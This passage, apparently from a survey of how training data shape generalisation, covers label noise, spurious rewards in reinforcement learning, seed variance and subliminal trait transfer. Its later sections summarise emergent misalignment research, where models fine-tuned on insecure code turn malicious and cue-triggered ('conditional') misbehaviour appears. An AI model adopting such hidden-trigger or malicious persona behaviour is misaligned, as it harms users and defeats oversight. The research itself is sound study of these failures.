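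*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) provides more direct evidence that procedures can transfer. Pretraining on artificial procedures improved performance on particular algorithmic tasks, which varied with the procedure. For multiplication, this pretraining worked better than pretraining on a web corpus, though some procedures did not help on other tasks.

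A simpler form of tracing compares a model's probabilities with phrase counts in the corpus. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) calls the rank correlation between the two "distributional memorisation". The counts can come from an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the corpus and predicts the next token from what followed that text there. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses such a model. A high correlation does not necessarily mean that the model is copying, because a model that has learned a rule will also agree with a corpus that follows the rule.

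### Models with secret corpora

Outsiders can't count the facts in a company's secret corpus, but counts from an open corpus can be a useful substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in five text corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora. For concept frequencies in image datasets, the correlations between datasets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97.

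Qu and Xie tested whether a public dataset can stand in for a secret one, using LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. One version of LLaVA used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are secret, and another used a CLIP model trained on the public LAION-400M. Pair counts from LAION-400M predicted accuracy about equally well for both, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.70 on questions about text in images. Kandpal and colleagues also estimated counts for GPT-3 from a smaller web corpus, but put the results in an appendix because they were unsure of the model's size, data and fine-tuning.

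If a company publishes a model's parameters but not its corpus, researchers can try to infer the corpus's contents from the parameters. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to estimate word frequencies from how OLMo stores relations, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth for 65% of answers, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. For a program trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%. Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana was mentioned 27,094 times, but the program estimated 5,826 mentions when it used Prince William as the subject and 131 when it used Prince Harry.

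These methods can indicate which facts or concepts a closed model is likely to handle badly, but they cannot establish whether a particular document was in its corpus. Counts from the open web will also miss private sources, synthetic text and examples added in later training.

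## Experiments with wrong answers in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Counting how often a corpus mentions a fact does not show whether those mentions are correct. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, researchers can control how many answers are wrong and measure the harm to the model. The harm ranges from almost none to leaving the model worse than it was before this training.

### Random errors in image labels

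In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added randomly labelled copies of images to correctly labelled training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small network recognised 91% of test digits after training with 100 randomly labelled copies for every correctly labelled image. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

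Random errors do little harm when they are spread evenly across the classes, because the correct label is still the most common. If a training set has one picture of a 7 with its correct label and 100 copies with random labels, about 10 of the copies will be labelled 7 by chance. The picture is then labelled 7 about 11 times and every other digit about 10 times. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that with enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if errors fall evenly on all *K* classes and the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. That limit is 50% for a yes-or-no label and 90% for ten digits, just above the 89% of labels that are wrong in this example.

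Systematic labelling errors do not cancel out. Rolnick and colleagues tested their effect by training with 20 noisy labels for every correct one and skewing the errors towards particular digits. With that much noise, if most of the wrong labels for images of 7 were 1, those images would be labelled 1 more often than 7. Accuracy stayed about the same until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

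Even when label noise is random, the network needs more correct labels to reach a given accuracy. To reach 90% on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when random ones outnumbered them 10 to 1, and about 10,000 at 50 to 1. These experiments added wrong labels without removing any correct ones, and replacing correct labels does more damage.

### Wrong targets in fine-tuning

Language models show a similar contrast between errors in the target and errors in the input. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) corrupted 20 to 40% of the examples used to fine-tune three models. One task was to classify reviews as positive or negative.

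| Model | Clean data | 20% of labels flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Typos in 40% of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

Typos had little effect because the labels were still correct. Flipped labels did more harm as their share approached 50%, the point at which the label-flip formula gives an effective sample size of zero for two classes. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with clean data, so individual figures may be off by several points.

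These flips were random, but real annotators tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of text. The paper cites Zhu and colleagues (2022), who found that BERT, an older language model, was robust to random label errors but much less robust to realistic ones.

### Worked solutions that end in a wrong answer

To teach a model to reason, developers usually fine-tune it on whole worked solutions, or reasoning traces. A trace with a wrong final answer may still contain many correct steps. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on correct solutions by people, on solutions by the larger Gemma-2-27B with correct final answers, and on solutions by Gemma-2-27B with wrong final answers.

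| Test | Fine-tuned model | Human solutions | Model solutions, right answer | Model solutions, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MBPP (short programs) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% |
| Countdown (reach a target number) | Gemma-2-2B | None available | 36% | 16% |

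Training on wrong-answer solutions beat training on human ones in every comparison shown. Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to style. At the start of training on MATH problems, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong-answer ones, so the wrong-answer solutions were closer to the model's own writing. To test the idea, the team had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions while keeping them correct. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, the larger model's best result with any training set. However, the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the model than the originals, and rewriting may also have made the steps easier to follow.

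The other explanation is that the final answer is a poor guide to whether the steps are correct. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions by Gemma-2-27B with wrong final answers and found that six had only minor problems. Of ten solutions with correct final answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the model counted some of the ways to choose a set of courses twice but still reached the correct total of 9.

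Havrilla and Iyer (2024), whom Chandra and colleagues cite, found that language models tolerate many local errors in their training data but are highly sensitive to even a few errors that corrupt all later steps. Suppose a problem asks how many pens are left after someone takes 20 from 12 boxes of 8. A solution that correctly finds 96 pens but then miscalculates 96 − 20 as 74 contains a local error, and a model can still learn the method from it. A solution that starts by adding 12 and 8 builds every later step on that mistake.

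Chandra and colleagues then asked Gemma-2-27B for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that reached the right answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when they made up a quarter of the training set, 14% at half and 8% when every solution was flawed. The model had scored 12% before fine-tuning. The flawed solutions were as close to the model's own style as the others, so a similar style helps only when enough of the steps are sound.

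Fine-tuning on human solutions was also a weak baseline on this test. It gave 17%, the same as showing the model four worked examples in its prompt without fine-tuning. In Countdown, where one wrong operation is enough to miss the target, training on solutions with right answers worked about twice as well as training on solutions with wrong answers.

### How a stored answer becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model no solution to imitate. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each against a stored answer or a test, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to the others in its group:

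advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group)/standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 14 and, in eight attempts, the model answers 14, 14, 12, 10, 10, 16, 20 and 28. Each answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise.

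| Stored answer | Matches | Advantage of matching answers | Advantage of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (correct) | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 (wrong) | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 950 (wrong) | 0 | None | 0 |

If the stored answer is 12, reinforcement learning favours the wrong solution and discourages both correct ones. If it is 950, all eight rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the problem. But fine-tuning trains the model on every wrong target, including those it would never have produced.

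### Errors a model can and cannot produce

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label like 12 active and one like 950 inactive. Formally, an inactive label has zero probability under the model, but in practice a label counts as inactive if it is unlikely to appear among the sampled answers.

Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained on 800 mathematics problems. Inactive noise replaced correct labels with text the model was unlikely to write, while active noise used wrong answers the model had just generated. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, where the model scored 24.8 before this training.

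| Share of labels wrong | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% inactive noise, the model gained 11 points even though only 80 labels were correct, but with 90% active noise it ended up worse than it started. At lower noise levels, scores under the two kinds of noise differed by less than 2 points on mathematics, but the gap was wider on three tests in other subjects (57.2 against 49.1 when half the labels were wrong).

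Early in training, the model's most common answer became correct more often, even on problems with wrong labels, presumably because practice on the other problems improved its general skill. Yang and colleagues used this to repair labels, replacing a stored answer with the model's most common one if that answer had been growing more frequent and had remained the most common over time. When half the labels were wrong, this raised the average mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9 under inactive noise and from 35.5 to 41.9 under active noise.

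### Large gains from wrong and random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier suggested that correct labels might hardly matter. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with extra mathematical pretraining, using rewards that ranged from accurate to meaningless. Before this training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
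|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the answer | +21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

To get wrong labels, Shao and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each problem and kept only the answers that did not match the stored solution. These labels were therefore active by Yang and colleagues' definition.

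Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a behaviour learned in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and predicted the output without being able to run it. These answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with meaningless rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Forcing the model to begin by saying it would use Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without further training. The same change reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lacked this skill, from 36.8% to 15.2%. Other behaviours must also contribute, because training on wrong answers still improved performance on MATH-500 when answers containing Python received no reward.

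Gains from coin-flip rewards are harder to explain, since the advantages average zero. The team suggests that clipping is the cause. Clipping limits how far an update can change a token's probability, typically to about 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20% without exceeding 1, so the upper limit has no effect on it, but a token at 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, training on coin flips improved or worsened the model by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipping under random rewards makes a model more confident, but that clipping does not provide a useful learning signal about the answers.

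### Checking the wrong labels

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the dataset of wrong answers used in *Spurious Rewards* and found that 8 of a sample of 20 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had marked a correct answer wrong because of its format. They used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem and GPT-5 to compare these with the dataset's answers, then checked samples by hand. They removed the 16.4% of answers judged correct, leaving 12,769 problems.

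Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on the cleaned set of wrong answers than after training on correct answers. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. The model trained on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for using the right format. Smaller shares of wrong labels also lowered scores, by an average of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong. Five modified algorithms, including one designed to correct for noisy rewards, did not close the gap.

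The wrong answers were easy to learn because the model already tended to give them. Its average reward during training was about two and a half times as high as with correct labels, and its solutions became shorter. After training, it still scored higher than before when given one attempt at each problem, but up to 6.1 points lower when given several, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

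Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as stored answers. Accuracy ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is consistent with the coin-flip result because the two kinds of random reward work differently. A coin flip rewards good and bad solutions equally often, whereas a random stored answer rewards only the solutions that match it, nearly all of which are wrong.

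Yang and colleagues' results make the collapse more surprising, since most random numbers should be inactive labels that only waste effort. A possible reason is that GRPO magnifies rare rewards. In a group of 16 answers, the size Zhu and Kang used, a single answer that matches the label gets an advantage of +3.87. Yang and colleagues' runs always included some correct labels to counteract chance matches, but here there were almost none.

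### Errors in a real dataset

Artificial errors may not resemble the mistakes people make, so Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. One author proposed corrections and another checked them. They found that 372 (62%) needed correcting.

Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original version of BIRD than after training on the corrected one. The test set was also corrected, so errors in it could not favour either version. The drop is about as large as the one from entirely wrong labels in mathematics, although 38% of the original BIRD examples were sound. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but human errors in BIRD are not random, so they may not cancel out.

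### Learning from eight examples

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing skills, a few training problems might be enough. Wang and colleagues (2025) reported large gains from a single example, and Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 26.0 points on MATH-500 with that method. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several models on eight randomly chosen problems. The gains below were measured at the point where the training reward levelled off.

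| Model | Steps until reward levelled off (mathematics) | MATH-500 gain from 8 mathematics problems | MATH-500 gain from 8 science problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 | +25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 | +32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 | +7.3 |

At that point, the models trained on eight mathematics problems did about as well on mathematics tests as models trained on 2,048 problems for the same number of steps. Training on science problems improved MATH-500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics problems. A model cannot learn much mathematics from eight science problems, so most of these gains must come from skills the models already had, or from better use of the answer format.

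Llama quickly earned full reward on its eight training problems but improved much less on new ones, and it needed at least 512 examples to generalise well. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it was memorising. Its solutions were more varied than Qwen's, although the team had expected models that memorise to produce less varied ones. But Llama's solutions were less faithful, meaning that the written steps supported the final answer less often. A language model that judged the solutions found a large gap between Llama and Qwen on correct answers to mathematics problems. Variety predicted generalisation only when the team excluded unfaithful solutions.

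Tolerance of wrong labels followed the same pattern. The team replaced a share of the stored answers with each model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, replacing up to 30% made little difference. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama's performance deteriorated in both subjects once the share reached 50%, as did Qwen's on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text. In mathematics, Llama's training reward hardly changed with the share of wrong labels, so it learned wrong answers as readily as right ones.

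### Baselines, labels and model families

The gains in *Spurious Rewards* depend heavily on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one and the study of a single example, and found that most reported too low a score for the untrained model. In standardised tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores about 64% on MATH-500, not the reported 49.4%. From that baseline, the gain is about 14 points with correct answers, 9 with wrong ones and 7 with coin flips. These figures may understate the gains, since a better test set-up could also raise the scores after training. But Shao and colleagues report in a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt can add 19.4 points without any training.

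Memorised test questions may also explain some of the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) shows that Qwen2.5 can often complete a MATH-500 problem from its opening part alone, while Llama cannot. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards steadily improved performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers under meaningless rewards to particular layers of Qwen models. In the original experiments, correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. The other rewards changed scores on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

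The label errors explain less of the disagreement than the papers' different comparisons do. Training on wrong answers scored 5 points lower than training on correct ones in *Spurious Rewards* and 9 points lower after Zhu and Kang's cleaning, though other training settings may explain part of the difference between these gaps. Shao and colleagues compared training on wrong answers with no training, while Zhu and Kang compared it with training on correct ones. A model can improve after training on wrong labels and still score several points below one trained on clean data. Shao and colleagues accept much of this in their revised abstract of February 2026, where they warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen without "genuine capability improvements".

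Pretraining explains the differences between model families better than it explains the harm from wrong labels. Meaningless rewards did little for Llama and OLMo, which is expected if such rewards mainly amplify skills that Qwen had already learned. But Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments used a Qwen model with strong mathematical pretraining, and it still lost accuracy when 10% of the labels were wrong. Strong pretraining seems to let a model keep most of its gain from further training despite wrong labels, but correct labels still work better.

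Rahman and colleagues tested pretraining's role most directly. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on solutions to 43,500 problems, with or without full reasoning traces. With both the extra pretraining and the traces, the model improved in each of three later training settings, which used only eight examples, 70% wrong labels, or the model's own majority answers as labels. With the traces but no extra pretraining, it made no meaningful progress under the wrong labels. With the extra pretraining but no traces, it improved modestly under the wrong labels and failed in the other two settings.

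The traces also made the model's reasoning more faithful, which fits the team's explanation. But the traces were also several times as long as the plain solutions and taught a different way of solving problems, so the experiment shows that training on traces helps, but not that faithfulness itself protects a model from wrong labels.

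## Cases that dataset properties do not explain

Wrong labels harmed Llama more than Qwen, probably because the two models were pretrained differently, which is still an effect of data. A stricter test is to train several models on the same data at every stage. If the properties of a dataset fully determined generalisation, those models would all generalise in the same way.

### Random seeds

The random seed is an arbitrary number, picked by the developer, that usually determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Changing only the seed does not change the size, coverage, diversity or label quality of the data.

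McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new questions of the same kind. But their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use "underspecification" for the general problem, in which training can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere.

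The models in those studies are now old, but the problem persists. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech recogniser based on a language model six times, each with a different random seed. On recordings like those in training, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error on recordings like those in training had the highest error on Common Voice. All six runs started from the same parameters, so the seeds affected the results mainly through the order of the data and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

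The average predictions of larger models depend less on the random seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token probabilities differed between models trained with different seeds at successive points in training. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The models also agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones.

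Particular abilities can still depend on chance. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models of these sizes and found that some abilities appear abruptly, when the model learns which earlier tokens it needs for the task. The point in training at which this happens varies with the seed.

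### How much of the variation is real

Some of the variation between seeds arises because a test set is only a sample, so two equally good models can get different scores on it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 over all possible test questions. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation came from real differences in quality between runs. The 66-point range on swapped sentences is also far too wide to be explained by sampling noise.

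Variation between runs is a problem for experiments on datasets too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its fine-tuning on the same corpus with different seeds. The variation from training was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question benchmark, which is ±3.4 points. A gap of two or three points between models fine-tuned on different datasets may therefore mean little if each dataset had only one run.

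Pretraining loss varies little between repeated runs. When Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model five times on the same 200 million tokens, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.008. Yet averaging the predictions of such models lowered the loss, which happens only if the models make different errors.

### Two rules that fit the same sentences

Chance can determine which of two rules a model learns. English speakers turn "The dog will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb (a linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (a hierarchical rule), and both rules give the right question for this sentence. They differ on "The dog that can swim will bark", where the linear rule wrongly produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

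*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small transformers on mixtures with different shares of sentences that favour a hierarchical rule. When that share reached 10%, average accuracy on the test of the rule jumped from near 0% to 80%. The average is misleading because individual models scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Raising the share made models more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but even at 100%, some random seeds produced models that learned a linear rule instead.

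Generalisation also depends on the network. With the share fixed at 90%, three-layer transformers mostly scored around 70%, and the paper concludes that they lacked the capacity to learn either rule fully. Most six-layer transformers scored 100%, and a few scored 0%. Similarly, in Wiedemer and colleagues' experiments with sprite images, a network with built-in composition generalised from data that an ordinary network could not.

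### Equal loss, unequal ability

Two models can predict text equally well and still differ in what they can do after further training. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found three such cases:

- Models kept improving on later tasks after their pretraining loss had levelled off.
- Ordinary training gave better models than an adversarial method that reached the same loss.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss.

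In the first two cases, the models also had the same architecture. The paper's explanation is implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The effect was strongest when the loss was close to its minimum, so it may be weaker for models trained on web text.

Recent large models show bigger gaps, but for a different reason. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

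*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimated the size of this gap for 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate for the best open models (13.3 points a year). The models differed in their training after pretraining, which uses its own data and rewards. The result is therefore evidence against relying on pretraining loss alone, but only weak evidence on whether data determine ability.

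### Preferences hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a preference, such as a liking for owls.
2. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to the preference.
3. A "student", usually a fresh copy of the same base model, trains on the sequences.
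4. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal. It names owls more often than a student trained on numbers from an unmodified model.

Size, coverage, diversity and label quality cannot predict this effect. Training on sequences from the teacher that prefers owls changes the student's favourite animal, while training on sequences from the unmodified model does not, even when the two sets are the same size and equally varied. Neither set covers animals, and neither contains wrong answers, since any list of numbers in the requested format is acceptable.

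Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial parameters towards the teacher, so imitating the teacher's numbers can also bring the student closer to the teacher's preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two later findings. First, the effect depends on a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would have made different predictions, and excluding those tokens from training mostly removes it. Second, the teacher's preference acts roughly like a fixed vector added to its internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector.

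In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters for all but the last row below. The middle column shows how often the student was more likely than any control student to name the animal, and the last column shows the typical gain in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
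|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect was statistically significant in every row, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary, as earlier work had suggested. But it makes a large difference. In the third row, teacher and student had pretrained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random initial parameters, yet most of the effect disappeared.

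The numbers contain a measurable trace of the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random, matching how often each number appeared in the teacher's output. These sequences kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. A frequency table could therefore show that two sets of sequences differ, but not that the difference is linked to "owl", because that link exists only inside the models.

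Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by comparing the teacher to a random network, in which similar outputs need not come from similar inputs. This explanation requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, which is hard to reconcile with the weaker transfer found between different models. Students can also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. In experiments with 30 colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often came to favour related colours, sometimes more than the teacher's own colour.

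Tang and colleagues studied only simple preferences, mostly in small models. The strongest transfer they found between different Pythia models often came after the student had been trained long enough to damage its general language ability.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

In emergent misalignment, a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of malicious answers of 20% on eight questions selected after the fact for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

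*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also summarises two controls from the original study. Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The code in the second control was as flawed as the code that did cause the effect, so counting errors in the answers would not have predicted the difference.

That control now looks less convincing. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version did misbehave when test prompts included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. The benign purpose had limited the misbehaviour to fewer situations.

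Mixing in harmless data had a similar effect. The team trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the questions included an instruction to fill in a code template, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when 20% of the training examples were insecure code. A model can therefore have a low rate on standard questions simply because they do not resemble its training data.

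### The same code in different models

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code versions scored on a ten-point alignment scale.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
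| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Only two models were affected with both seeds, and larger models were generally affected more (correlation with size 0.67). Misalignment rates also depend on how researchers measure them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore used one procedure for eight models and 13 datasets, and warns that a loss of general ability can look like misalignment.

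Misalignment appeared late in training. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came after 8 of 40 steps. But each run went through its examples only once, so a model stopped at step 8 had seen only about a fifth of the data. The early-stopping result therefore compares models trained on different amounts of data, unlike the comparisons between models and seeds.

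### Better descriptions of the data

One explanation relies on what models learn in pretraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Whichever field the questions came from, training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret, the team found a feature that was active in all the misaligned models. They called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned behaviour, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed that behaviour.

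On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice brings out a kind of character that the model already represents. Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misconduct caused by training on insecure code. This suppression may be incomplete, since Dubiński and colleagues could still trigger misconduct with code-like prompts after 10,000 harmless examples.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is instead ordinary generalisation from the training data. They averaged the original model's internal activations on the training prompts, then measured how far the activations for each of 822 real user prompts were from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. Before fine-tuning,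 the correlation was −0.07.

The correlation would be weaker for individual prompts, because the team averaged them in groups of up to 20 and reported each model's best layer. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a malicious answer. The format of the training data still clearly mattered, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the rate of misalignment by about half. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards.

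Distance from the training data is a form of coverage, measured in the model's own representations instead of by topic. It helps predict which prompts will produce bad responses, so it partly supports the data-centred view. It does not explain why training on insecure code leads to malicious responses instead of just bad code, or why the same model trained with different random seeds gives different results. It also depends on the model, so nobody can compute it from the dataset alone.

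### Choosing a corpus with small runs

Developers often choose a corpus by training small models on several candidates. *DataDecide* (2025) tested this method by pretraining models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora. When two corpora were compared, the one that gave better results with 150-million-parameter models was also better with 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

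Predicting results from small runs took much less compute for the exam questions of MMLU and ARC than for HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Results on SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, were hard to predict at every scale. Even the study's largest models were small, so it does not show whether the rankings would hold at the size of current commercial models. They might not, because in Mohri and colleagues' experiments unfiltered text overtook filtered text only with larger models and longer training.

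### The faster fall in pretraining loss

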